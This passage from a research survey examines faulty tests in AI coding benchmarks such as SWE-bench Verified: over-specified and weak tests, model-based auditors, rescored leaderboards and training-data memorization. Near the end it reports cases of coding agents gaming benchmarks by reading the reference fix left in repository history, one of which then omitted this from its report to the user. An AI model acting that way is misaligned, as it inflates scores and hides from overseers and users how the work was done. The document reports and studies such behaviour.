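It was better at finding faults in the instructions than in the evaluation. It exactly identified nine of the ten faults that the researchers classified as problems with the instructions, but only three of the seven they classified as problems with the evaluation. One fault it missed was a test that required building a program with `make` and rejected valid builds made with `cmake`. These numbers are small, and the categories overlap. For example, one fault classified under instructions was a test that required a file path the task never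 mentioned, which is also over-specification.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues also checked samples of the tool's findings by hand. They found that 73% of 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks were fully correct in static mode, compared with 92% of 25 major findings from Verified in trajectory mode. Because the samples came from different benchmarks, they don't show how much the extra evidence from agents' past attempts helped. Those attempts also show which tasks agents failed, so an auditor could mistake a hard task for an unfair one. The tool did flag some tasks that agents had passed, which is evidence that it wasn't just repeating their results.

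BenchGuard (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*) needs only one model call per task to compare the instructions, the reference solution, the evaluation script and the description of the computing environment. This can expose choices that the solution makes but the instructions don't mention. In one biology task, the instructions asked for the correlation between gene length and average expression, but the reference program first discarded some genes based on their expression levels. A scientist who followed the instructions could get a different answer.

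BenchGuard found 12 faults in one scientific benchmark that the benchmark's authors confirmed, which shows that it finds real problems but not how many it misses. BixBench, a biology benchmark in which experts had independently corrected 24 faults, provided a better test of its detection rate. The best single model exactly identified 13 of them (54%), and five models together identified 20 (83%). Auto Benchmark Audit identified 15 with the best single model, so opening files and running commands added only two.

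Tu and colleagues counted a fault as found if any model reported it, whereas Aggarwal and Hu required both judges to agree. Counting any report catches more faults but leaves more findings for someone to sort through. The five models produced 383 findings for 50 tasks, including duplicates. Tu and colleagues left benchmarks like SWE-bench, where agents resolve issues in whole repositories, for future work.

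### Finding the right fault

A tool can flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. Park (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, tested models on faults that benchmark creators had acknowledged when they released corrected versions. Counting every flag on a faulty task as a success, rather than only flags that identified the actual fault, overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points. By the stricter measure, an auditor based on GPT-5.4 found 35% to 60% of the faults.

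Aggarwal and Hu's 89% counts flags whether or not the judge's explanation is correct. Their judges look for only one kind of fault, so a flag is less likely to be right by chance, but a judge could still object to a harmless detail and overlook the one that makes the test reject correct fixes.

Park also found that more access can make an auditor worse. When GPT-5.4 could run the benchmark's grader, it tended to attribute failures to its own code instead of the benchmark. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake. The choice of model mattered more than how the audit was designed.

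### What the tools cost

All of these methods are cheap compared with human review:

| Method | Evidence it doesn't use | Approximate cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | Varies | $100 |
| Aggarwal and Hu's two judges | Repository, reference fix, discussions | $0.07 |
| PAIChecker | Agents' attempts | $0.08–0.23 |
| BenchGuard, five models | Agents' attempts, unless someone adds them | $0.29 |
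| Auto Benchmark Audit, static mode | Agents' attempts | $0.42 on Verified |

The most practical use is to let a tool choose which tasks people review, as OpenAI did in its July audit of Pro. At $100 per task, reviewing only the 117 flagged tasks in Verified would cost about $11,700, compared with $50,000 for all 500. By the estimates above, reviewers would miss about 12 over-specified tasks and spend time clearing about 15 sound ones.

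When a judge flags tests as over-specified and describes a correct fix they would reject, someone can also check the claim by writing that fix and running the tests on it. Failed patches from earlier agents may already contain similar fixes, which is why Aggarwal and Hu reran such patches against loosened tests.

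## How much do over-specified tests change scores and rankings?

On average, the 30 best submissions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard resolve 31% of the tasks that both of Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged as over-specified, but 88% of the other tasks. This gap could arise because the flagged tests reject correct patches or because the flagged tasks are harder.

The tasks' estimated difficulty explains only a small part of the gap. Aggarwal and Hu also compared the resolve rates by estimated time to fix:

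| Estimated time to fix | Average resolve rate, flagged tasks | Average resolve rate, other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 16% | 68% |

The gap is just over 50 points in every row. Agents even do worse on flagged tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes than on other tasks estimated to take over an hour. If they had resolved flagged tasks as often as other tasks with the same time estimate, they would have averaged about 83% on the flagged tasks.

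None of this shows that the failed patches were correct. The time estimates are rough, and tasks in the same row can differ a lot in how hard they are for an agent. The judges may also have flagged some tests because they cover many unusual inputs, and a patch that fails such a test may be wrong.

### Loosening the tests and rerunning old patches

Aggarwal and Hu removed the questionable requirements from the flagged tests and checked whether patches that had failed would now pass. They did not need to rerun any agents because the patches behind the leaderboard are public.

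The analysis covers failed patches from the top 30 submissions on flagged tasks. It includes only patches that failed at least one evaluation test but no existing-behavior tests, since a patch that breaks existing behavior would still fail if the evaluation tests were looser. That left 2,186 patches on 108 of the 117 flagged tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two judges, then edited the tests. It received the issue, the test patch, the names of the evaluation tests, the reference fix, both judges' explanations and the lines they flagged. It did not receive any agent's patch, so it couldn't tailor the tests to one.

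The model was instructed to loosen only the checks on details the issue leaves open. For example, it could replace a check for an exact error message with a check for the exception type, or compare two lists without regard to order. It could empty a test if the whole test covered behavior that nobody had requested. It could also leave everything unchanged if its assessment differed from the judges'.

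Aggarwal and Hu accepted a set of relaxed tests only if it met three conditions:

1. At least one evaluation test still fails on the old code. Otherwise, an agent could pass by doing nothing.
2. The reference fix passes every test, which shows that the edits haven't broken anything.
3. Patches that resolved the original task still resolve it, which shows that the model hasn't introduced a new demand. This check used every successful patch from the top 30 submissions, plus some from lower-ranked ones if there were fewer than five.

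If a check failed, the model received the test output and could try again, for up to three attempts in total. It produced acceptable tests for 93 tasks, nearly always on the first attempt, and declined to edit the other 15. The median edit changed 11 lines.

Finally, Aggarwal and Hu graded the failed patches again with the relaxed tests. They also reran the original tests and gave no credit to patches whose published failure didn't recur, since loosening the tests couldn't explain why those patches passed.

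Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) passed, counting every patch on the 15 declined tasks as a failure. Among the patches that were rerun, 72% passed. The 95% confidence interval for the 61% is 52% to 69%, which is wide for so many patches because all the patches for a task are run against the same relaxed tests and tend to pass or fail together.

### What the controls rule out

Loosening a test never makes it reject more patches, and it usually lets some extra ones through even if the original test was fair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore repeated the procedure on the 296 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of these, 79 had suitable failed patches, with 417 patches in total.

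| | Flagged tasks, judges' findings shown | Flagged tasks, no findings shown | Unflagged tasks, forced to loosen | Unflagged tasks, no findings shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 108 | 108 | 79 | 79 |
| Tasks with acceptable relaxed tests | 93 | 82 | 76 | 0 |
| Failed patches | 2,186 | 2,186 | 417 | 417 |
| Patches that now pass | 61% | 49% | 29% | 0% |

In the forced control, the model was told that reviewers had found the tests fair, but that it still had to loosen the one requirement that a correct but differently written fix would be most likely to miss. Only 29% of patches then passed, 32 points below the 61% (95% confidence interval for the difference, 14 to 50 points). This suggests that the 61% was not just the usual effect of weakening a test.

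The forced edits were smaller, with a median of five lines, but their size doesn't seem to explain the lower rate. On flagged tasks, the pass rate was no higher for larger edits. It was 77% when the model changed one to five lines and 66% when it changed 16 or more.

Even so, 29% is high for tests that both judges considered fair. Five tasks account for 96 of the 120 patches that passed, and only 8% of patches passed on the other 74 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected two to four of the newly passing patches for each of the five tasks. On four of them, the inspected patches fixed the case reported in the issue but missed a related case that the deleted requirement had covered, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. The fifth task was borderline.

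The forced control therefore probably didn't uncover many over-specified tests that the judges had missed. But it shows that a single bad edit can let many incomplete patches pass, and some of the edits to flagged tests may have done the same.

Even with the forced control, the gap between flagged and unflagged tasks could have come from the judges' findings, which the model had only for the flagged tasks. Aggarwal and Hu therefore reran both groups with identical instructions, no findings, and the option to leave the tests alone. On flagged tasks, 49% of the patches passed. The model declined to change any of the 79 unflagged tasks, so none of their patches passed. The findings had made the edits more effective, but they didn't cause the gap.

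The 0% is weaker evidence than it looks because there were no relaxed tests to run, so no patch could have passed. The figure reflects only the model's classification of the tests as fair. Claude Opus 5.5 had already classified them that way as a judge, and Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge that the result partly repeats that earlier verdict. The forced control is more informative because it ran real patches against changed tests.

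The flagged tasks are also the hardest for agents, so a fair comparison should use tasks that agents solve about equally often. Among tasks that up to half of the top 30 submissions resolved, 72% of the rerun patches passed on flagged tasks and 42% passed in the forced control. Among tasks that 51% to 89% of those submissions resolved, the figures were 69% and 26%. Difficulty for agents therefore doesn't explain the result either, at least for tasks on which the judges agreed. Both groups exclude the 87 tasks that only one judge flagged, because Aggarwal and Hu had used them to develop the editing instructions.

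### What happens to the leaderboard

If every newly passing patch counted as a success, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks (median 45), or 6.6 to 12 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. The patches that passed in the forced control would add only two to six tasks per submission.

The extra tasks change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, by up to ten places:

| Submission | Tasks resolved | Rank | Newly passing patches | New total | New rank |
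|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 396 | 1 | 41 | 437 | 3 |
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 394 | 3 | 45 | 439 | 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 384 | 6 | 54 | 438 | 2 |
| JoyCode | 373 | 14 | 33 | 406 | 24 |
| mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 | 359 | 23 | 60 | 419 | 14 |

JoyCode originally resolved 14 more tasks than mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2, but after rescoring it is 13 tasks behind. JoyCode gains the fewest tasks of any submission, and mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 gains the most. JoyCode's gain may be small because it had already passed more of the over-specified tests, or because more of its failed patches were really wrong. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

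Ranks change easily here because the scores are close. Only 43 tasks separate first place from thirtieth, and the submissions' gains differ by up to 27 tasks. The broad order changes less than the individual ranks. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings of these 30 submissions is about 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Over-specified tests therefore matter most for comparisons between submissions with similar scores, which are often the comparisons people care about.

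### Why these gains are upper bounds

The new totals show the most that each submission could have lost to the flagged tests. The real loss is probably smaller, because a patch that passes a relaxed test may still be wrong in the part that the test no longer checks.

The relaxed test for pylint-4661, for example, accepts `~/.local/share/pylint`, the folder that follows from the issue but that the original test rejected. It also accepts nearly any other absolute path containing the name pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`, a temporary folder that the issue gives no reason to use. The three checks can't catch this kind of mistake because they use only the unrepaired code and patches known to pass, not patches that look plausible but are wrong.

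Aggarwal and Hu inspected only a small sample of the 1,331 newly passing patches, so nobody knows how many are correct. Subtracting the control's 29% from the 61% wouldn't tell us, because in the forced control the model had to delete a requirement even if it judged all of them fair. On flagged tasks, it looked for requirements that the issue didn't support, so its deletions probably let through fewer incorrect patches.

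The upper bound also covers only flagged tasks. Agents may have lost more credit on over-specified tasks that the judges missed, or that only one of them flagged. A fully corrected leaderboard would also have to remove credit for incorrect fixes that passed the tests, and *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this changes the order of the rankings too.

### Repairs to other benchmarks

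In *Longtail-SWE*, Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) also ran the same patches against old and repaired tests. Their benchmark has 202 tasks in 13 programming languages that other benchmarks rarely cover, such as Haskell and Swift. For 63 of the tasks, they revised the tests without changing the description, so any change in the score on those tasks comes from the tests alone.

The repairs raised the resolve rate on these tasks from 29.1% to 67.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 15.2% to 31.0% for Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model. The gap between them grew from 14 points to 36. Unfair tests can hide differences like this because a test that rejects almost every correct patch gives both models a zero, even if one is much better.

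The effect is probably a different size on Verified. The original tests for these 63 tasks had not gone through human screening like OpenAI's for Verified, and the repairs tightened some tests as well as loosening others. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped revise the tests, which may have favored its own patches. The task selection may have put Qwen at a disadvantage, because Dobrovolskii and colleagues removed most of the tasks it had solved in all three of its trial runs.

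Rankings changed less on Terminal-Bench 2, the set of 89 command-line tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the tasks and ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores moved by up to 12 points and ranks by up to three places, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.958. A higher correlation is expected here because these agents' scores are much further apart than those of the top 30 on Verified.

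Five of the 28 repaired tasks account for 63% of the total change in pass rates. On these five, at most 15% of attempts had passed before the repairs because the tests rejected valid solutions. After the repairs, more than half passed.

The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version. Some repairs had made the tests stricter, and most of the repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents rarely solve under any tests. Buchanan and colleagues also fixed outdated software and tight memory limits, so the score changes don't reflect over-specified tests alone. The agents made new attempts instead of resubmitting old patches, so some of the change is due to chance.

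### Dropping suspect tasks instead

A simpler method is to delete the suspect tasks and recalculate the scores from the rest, which requires only the published results for each task. Wang and colleagues removed the 68 Verified tasks on which they had found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request. Of the 131 agents on the leaderboard, 84 changed rank, mostly by one or two places and never by more than five. Nine of the top ten positions changed. Resolve rates rose by an average of 2.77 points, with individual changes ranging from −0.24 to +4.49 points.

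The change in an agent's score follows from a short formula, in which d is the share of tasks dropped:

change = d ÷ (1 − d) × (resolve rate on all tasks − resolve rate on dropped tasks)

With 68 of 500 tasks dropped, d ÷ (1 − d) is about 0.16, so an average rise of 2.77 points means that the agents' average resolve rate was about 18 points lower on the dropped tasks than on the full benchmark.

The formula gives the same result whether agents failed the dropped tasks because the tests were unfair or because the tasks were hard. Verified has 34 tasks that none of the 131 agents has solved. Deleting them would raise a score of 75% to 80.5%, even if all 34 were fair. Wang and colleagues likewise caution that their correlation isn't causal evidence. Their result also covers more than over-specified tests.

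The paper on Auto Benchmark Audit reports a much larger increase of 9.9 percentage points on Verified. The abstract doesn't make the unit clear, but the corresponding chart uses percentage points, and the scores of individual submissions fit that reading. A relative increase of 9.9% would add about 7.5 points to a score of 76%, but each of the top 15 submissions in the new ranking gains at least 10.7 points, and the leader goes from 79.2% to 90.8%.

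Wang, Bianchi and colleagues got this increase by dropping every task in which their auditor had found a major or minor fault, including unclear instructions and problems with the software environment. When they dropped only the tasks with major faults, the typical leading submission gained about five points. The choice of which tasks to drop also affects the ranking. Warp, a coding agent in 11th place, rises to fourth when they drop both groups but falls to 15th when they drop only the tasks with major faults.

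The auditor had also seen which tasks agents failed, so part of the increase may come from hard tasks that it wrongly marked as faulty.

### What dropping and repairing each assume

The top 30 submissions resolve 74% of Verified on average. Dropping the 117 tasks flagged by Aggarwal and Hu raises that average to 88%. Repairing the same tasks instead raises it to 83%, even if every newly passing patch counts as correct.

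Dropping the flagged tasks gives a higher score than the most generous estimate from repairing them, because agents do worse on these tasks than on the others even when the tests are relaxed. Relaxing the tests raises the average resolve rate on flagged tasks from 31% to at most 69%. Some of the remaining gap may be due to tests that are still too strict, including those on the 15 tasks that the model left unchanged. But the flagged tasks also tend to be harder, so dropping them leaves an easier benchmark.

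Deleting tasks can also remove some that would help distinguish between agents. Deleting a task that no agent resolves raises every score by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas fairer tests might show which agents can solve it. Of the 1,331 newly passing patches, 545 were for tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had resolved.

Discarding tasks with suspected faults does even more harm when tasks are scarce. Dobrovolskii and colleagues calculate that an earlier procedure, which rejects such tasks instead of repairing them, would have left only 68 of their 202 tasks.

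People who repair a task assume that the new version still measures the same skill and still catches wrong patches. Someone has to judge whether that is true for each task, and the judgment can be wrong, as the `/tmp/pylint` example shows. Dropping a task can't introduce this kind of error.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods to revise the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. They refused to loosen hidden tests because they believed a weaker test changes what the benchmark measures. They usually added requirements that the tests checked but the description left out, and usually dropped tasks whose tests were themselves at fault. In all, they repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89.

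They checked each new description by having an engineer who had never seen the original task write a fix from the text alone, and kept the revision only if that fix passed. On 18 of 27 tasks with revised descriptions, every AI system they had tried on the old version had failed. All the leading systems now solve 15 of them. The tests are just as strict as before, and scores rose because the agents had a more detailed description, so the higher scores don't show whether the earlier patches were correct.

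## Do tests that are too weak cancel the effect?

Weak tests raise scores and over-specified tests lower them, so the two errors partly cancel in the average across agents, but not for each agent. Less capable agents gain most from weak tests because they submit more wrong patches, while more capable agents lose most to over-specified tests because they submit more correct ones.

### A patch that passes but breaks something else

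In Django, a developer can set a default sort order for each kind of record with the `Meta.ordering` setting. Suppose a library's website sorts books by title, and someone requests the number of books by each author. The database should form one group per author. If it also groups by title, nearly every count is 1.

The task django-14122 comes from a ticket on Django's bug tracker about this kind of mistake. An earlier fix had stopped Django from sorting such queries by the default field, but Django still added that field to the grouping. With the reference fix, Django doesn't add sort fields to the grouping when the order is only the default one.

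A coding agent called Gru removed the step. With its patch, Django also leaves out sort fields that a developer explicitly requests with `order_by()`. Those fields belong in the grouping. PostgreSQL, for instance, normally rejects queries that sort groups by a column that isn't part of the grouping. The patch passes because the single evaluation test uses only a default order and the existing-behavior tests don't cover the explicit case either.

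Gerek and colleagues caught the mistake with a checklist item on explicit sort fields. The patch scored 0.083 and the reference fix 0.958. That gap exaggerates the fault, because some of the other items required the reference fix's method, and the grading model took points off for behavior the patch had preserved.

### How many accepted patches are wrong?

Wang, Pradel and Liu examined the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* When they ran all of each project's test files instead of only those from the pull request, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to compare an agent's patch with the reference fix and write a test that one passes and the other fails. PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference fix.

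A patch that behaves differently may still be correct, since an issue may allow both versions. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and were certain that 22 were wrong. Combining both checks, they estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which adds about six points to the agents' scores.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write additional tests, then reviewed the cases where an agent's patch and the reference fix gave different results. It found gaps in the tests for 26 Verified tasks and for seaborn-3010, a task from the original SWE-bench that isn't part of Verified. The seaborn issue asks that a curve-fitting function in a charting library handle missing data. The original test has missing values in both columns, `x` and `y`. One agent's patch removes the missing values from each column separately, so if only `x` has any, the columns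 end up with different lengths and the function raises an error.

They also found that the harness sometimes parsed its own output incorrectly. When the report on a test ran over two lines, the harness could record a description as the test's name and lose the result. Correcting both problems removed 169 passes from the Verified leaderboard.

SWE-ABS, a later tool, had a much larger effect. Yu and colleagues had a language model write tests for the code that the reference fix affects. The model then wrote faulty versions of the fix that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 Verified submissions. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. On 150 sampled tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-ABS lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified, so harder tasks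 don't necessarily come with stronger tests.

Tests written from the reference fix can also be over-specified. SWE-ABS includes a step that loosens such tests, but when the researchers read all 500 tasks, they still found 53 with new tests that depended on details of the reference fix. They revised or removed those tests. Wu and colleagues point out that the number of affected tasks doesn't show how many correct patches the tests would reject.

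Even after the repairs, those 53 tasks account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, or 23%, although they make up only 11% of the benchmark. Some of the rejected patches may therefore be correct. The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by hand into types of error, but they had no category for a correct patch.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that SWE-ABS can penalize choices the task leaves open, such as the exact text of an error message. Its tool audits passing patches one at a time. An AI agent lists the requirements in the task description and writes tests for any that the patch seems to violate. A test counts only if the reference fix passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then checks that the description supports the test, without using the reference fix to decide what the task requires. If most models miss a requirement that the description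 only implies, the tool treats this as a flaw in the description rather than the patch.

| Audit | Passing patches | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff and full developer tests | Three agents on Verified | About 11% |
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 from the top 30 on Verified | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS | The same 11,041 | 19.8% |
| TestJack | 805 by GPT-5.6 Sol on Verified | 7.6% |
| TestJack | 751 by GPT-5.6 Sol on Pro | 29.2% |

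The figures vary widely even within Verified, partly because the audits looked at different agents and some searched harder than others. TestJack also rejected 43.5% of passing patches on DeepSWE, where Datacurve had reported a wrong-acceptance rate of 0.3%. Both figures depend on language models' judgments, and the two audits evidently apply very different standards.

### The effect on an agent's score

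Let p be the share of tasks that an agent solves correctly, a the share of its correct patches that the tests reject, and b the share of its wrong patches that the tests accept. Then:

score = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

The first term counts correct patches that pass, and the second counts wrong patches that pass. For illustration, suppose a is 0.10 and b is 0.20:

| Tasks solved correctly | Lost to over-specified tests | Gained from weak tests | Score |
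|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 points | 14 points | 41% |
| 67% | 6.7 points | 6.7 points | 67% |
| 95% | 9.5 points | 1 point | 86.5% |
| 100% | 10 points | 0 points | 90% |

The errors balance when pa = (1 − p)b, which means p = b ÷ (a + b), or about 0.67 here. An agent with a lower p scores too high, and one with a higher p scores too low. Even a perfect agent can't score above 1 − a, or 90%.

We can also write the formula as score = b + (1 − a − b)p. In this example, 1 − a − b is 0.7, so two agents that are really ten points apart appear seven points apart. The errors shrink differences between agents even when the average score is right.

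The best original result on SWE-bench was about 2%, and at that level weak tests were almost the only source of error that could matter. Leading agents now pass most of Verified, so over-specified tests can reject many more correct patches.

The audits' percentages have to be converted to estimate b, the share of wrong patches that pass, because they measure the share of passing patches that are wrong. The top 30 submissions in the SWE-ABS study passed 73.6% of their tasks. If all of the study's rejections were right, 14.6% of the tasks had wrong patches that passed and 59% had correct ones. If the patches that failed, on the other 26.4% of tasks, were all wrong too, b would be 14.6 ÷ (14.6 + 26.4), or about 0.36. With TestJack's rate of 7.6% of passing patches, b would be about 0.17. Both estimates would be higher if some of the failed patches were correct.

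Weak tests add about 14.6 points to the average score according to SWE-ABS, or 5.6 points at TestJack's rate. Aggarwal and Hu's relaxed versions of over-specified tests would restore at most 8.9 points, averaged over a slightly different top 30. By this rough comparison, the average Verified score could be about six points too high or three points too low, depending on which audit of weak tests is more accurate.

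### Why a correct average can still produce an unfair ranking

Even if wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted fixes cancelled exactly across a leaderboard, one agent might still lose credit for a correct date widget while another gained credit for a faulty database query. The ranking would be fair only if these errors changed every agent's score by the same net amount.

The evidence suggests weak tests don't cancel the effect of over-specified ones. When Yu and colleagues applied the SWE-ABS tests, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code lost 16.6 points and fell from first to fifth. The runner-up, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, lost only 12 points and took first place. All 30 submissions changed rank.

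Correcting both errors can change the ranking again. TRAE originally scored 78.8% and Atlassian Rovo Dev 76.8%. Subtracting the SWE-ABS losses (16.6 and 15.6 points) and adding the most each could gain from relaxed tests (9.0 and 10.8 points) gives 71.2% for TRAE and 72.0% for Rovo Dev. These totals are only illustrative, because the newly accepted patches haven't been run against the SWE-ABS tests and some might fail them.

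The values of a and b can also change with an agent's ability. Gerek and colleagues compared the checklist scores of passing and failing patches from 15 agents and found a gap of 0.48 for the weakest agent and 0.06 for the strongest. The share of failed patches that passed some evaluation tests rose from 3.8% for the weakest agent to 29.8% for the strongest.

One explanation is that strong agents' wrong patches are often nearly correct. Weak tests would be less likely to catch these, so b would rise with ability, and strong agents would benefit more than the formula predicts with a fixed b. Another explanation is that more of the strong agents' failed patches are actually correct, in which case over-specified tests are lowering their scores. Both may be true, and checklist scores alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

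### Are review standards fair requirements?

Project maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes every test. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 of the original human fixes, without being told who or what had written each one.

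The projects had once merged all of the human fixes, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR measured the models against that baseline. After this adjustment, the models' merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below their test score. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests and were written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025.

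Maintainers rejected some of the passing patches because they failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but rejected others because the code was wordy or didn't follow the project's style. Patches in the second group can still be correct in the sense used here, so wrong acceptances may make up less than half of the passing patches. The models also couldn't revise their patches after a review, as human contributors usually can.

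METR also checked for wrong rejections by having maintainers review 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found valid patches on only one task. This seems to conflict with the much higher estimates of over-specified tests in Verified, but METR didn't choose the patches at random, and with only 27 tasks, a true rate of almost 20% would still be plausible. A maintainer might also refuse a correct patch over its style, which would hide a wrong rejection by the tests.

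Some review standards affect users directly, including those for the content of error messages. In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 303 tasks across 75 Python projects, based on requests that reviewers had made on real pull requests. Each task has one set of tests for the reported bug and another for the reviewer's requirement. About half of the tasks involve the behavior or content of errors.

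In one task, the data library pandas should raise an error when a user tries to save a data type that the file format doesn't support. The added requirement is that the message must name the type. The test checks that the message contains `complex128` but accepts any wording around it. A reviewer could reasonably request this, because naming the type helps the user find the problem. The test for astropy-13033, by contrast, requires one exact sentence when many others would be just as useful.

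The four models in the study produced 644 patches that fixed the reported bug, but 221 of these (34%) violated the reviewer's requirement, even though the models had received it in writing. When He and colleagues left the requirement out of the task, the share of GPT-5.5's working patches that met it fell from 70.5% to 54.6%. These rates don't apply to SWE-bench, because a language model created the tasks by planting bugs in existing code and adapting reviewers' requests from other projects.

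The tests were identical with and without the written requirement. They fairly checked whether a model followed instructions if it had read the requirement, but they were over-specified if it hadn't, unless the surrounding code made the requirement clear. A benchmark that adds review standards to its hidden tests without stating them may catch more poor patches, but it will also reject more patches that did everything the task asked.

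## How can a model pass a test it could not have foreseen?

On average, the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified resolve about 36 of the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged as over-specified. An agent that resolves one of these tasks must have supplied the details that the issue leaves open. It may have inferred them from the repository, made the same choice as the original author, guessed what the tests would check, or reproduced the fix from its training data.

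### Inference, habit, guesswork and memory

Some details that tests require follow from the repository's conventions. On pylint-4551, for example, the existing helper `get_visibility` suggests the required name, `get_annotation`. An agent can pass such a test by reading the neighboring code, as a careful new contributor would.

An agent can also match the original author without any hint, because most programmers would make the same choice. Nearly every leading agent passes the test that requires a de-duplicated list in a particular order, and Aggarwal and Hu take this as a sign that agents generally choose what such tests expect. But a popular choice can also fail the test. On django-16667, 13 of 15 agents extended the existing error handler, and all 13 failed.

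Guessing what the tests will check is a different skill. Hidden tests usually come from the pull request, which often does more than the issue asks, so an agent is more likely to pass if it does more too. On django-13794, it could add support for `+` to all of Django's lazy objects in case a test uses it, even though the issue concerns only one template filter. This carries little penalty in a benchmark, where nobody reviews the patch for unnecessary changes.

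Finally, the model's training data may include the answer, whether in the fix itself, later versions of the project's code, the pull request discussion, or release notes that describe the change.

In some benchmarks an agent can also look the answer up. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports Datacurve's finding that some Claude models read the reference fix in the repository history left in SWE-Bench Pro's containers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a similar case from the company's monitoring, in which a coding agent found the reference solution in a repository's history, picked a name partly "to match the reference", and didn't mention this in its report to the user.

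A passing patch rarely shows how the agent arrived at the detail. Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models to supply the missing details from the issue, both with and without the repository, and comparing models released at different times. If a model can supply a detail only with the repository, it probably inferred it. If it can do so without the repository, it may remember the fix or share the author's habits. Testing models trained before the fix existed could help separate those two explanations, but most of Verified's fixes date from before 2023, and nearly all the leading models were trained on later data.

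### What GPT-5.2 remembered

OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own models, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2 percentage points of the benchmark score, slightly more than the best score had risen in the preceding six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). OpenAI doesn't list the 31 tasks or explain how GPT-5.2 solved each one, but it did publish part of the model's reasoning on django-14725.

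Django's model formsets let website users edit several database records on one page. The issue is a request for a way to stop users from creating new records there, and the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. Existing formset options have names such as `can_delete` and `can_order`, so an engineer who followed the pattern might have chosen `can_add`, and the tests would have rejected the patch even though it worked.

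In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentions `edit_only` by name and says it was introduced around Django 4.1 or 4.2. The parameter was introduced in 4.1, and OpenAI concludes that the model knew the release notes. The model then decides to add the parameter, guessing that hidden tests will check the new behavior.

This kind of leak is hard to prevent. OpenAI recommends that benchmark creators password-protect their datasets and mark them with canary strings, which are unique text that lets AI developers find and exclude a document. Neither measure would keep Django's release notes out of training data. AI companies have a good reason to include the notes, because people ask models how to use current versions of Django.

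To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had each task's description, reference fix and tests, and could try different approaches over 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. One judge model rated how much new information each answer contained, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three questioned models reproduced parts of some tasks, such as the exact fix, a comment in the code, or wording from the description.

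The probe shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled. Persistent questioning may also bring out memorized details that a model wouldn't use while fixing a bug. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Later studies of memorization

In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the issue text for nine Verified tasks and had it answer each one in five separate sessions. For each of two tasks, django-11451 and django-11099, all five answers were identical and close to the reference fix. They arrived within six seconds and passed every test, although the model hadn't seen the repository.

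Both changes are so small that the model could produce identical answers without having memorized the fix. The description that Gemini reproduced for django-11099 in OpenAI's probe already contains the corrected pattern. To write a patch that fits a file it wasn't shown, the model must have memorized Django's code, but it could have done that without memorizing the change. On astropy-7606, the model gave nearly the same answer five times, and that answer differed from the reference fix.

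Song also found a case where a model showed no sign of using a suspected memory of the task. Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted a comment from the code behind astropy-13236 when OpenAI's prober asked for it, but Opus 4.6, a later version, wrote varied fixes for the same task and reasoned about the problem each time.

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, estimates how much scores depend on having seen the fixes. It first tests whether a model has trained on a repository by giving the model the beginnings of distinctive pieces of code and counting how often it completes them exactly. It then checks whether the fix was still in the repository's code when the model's training data ended. If both are true, the model has probably seen the fix.

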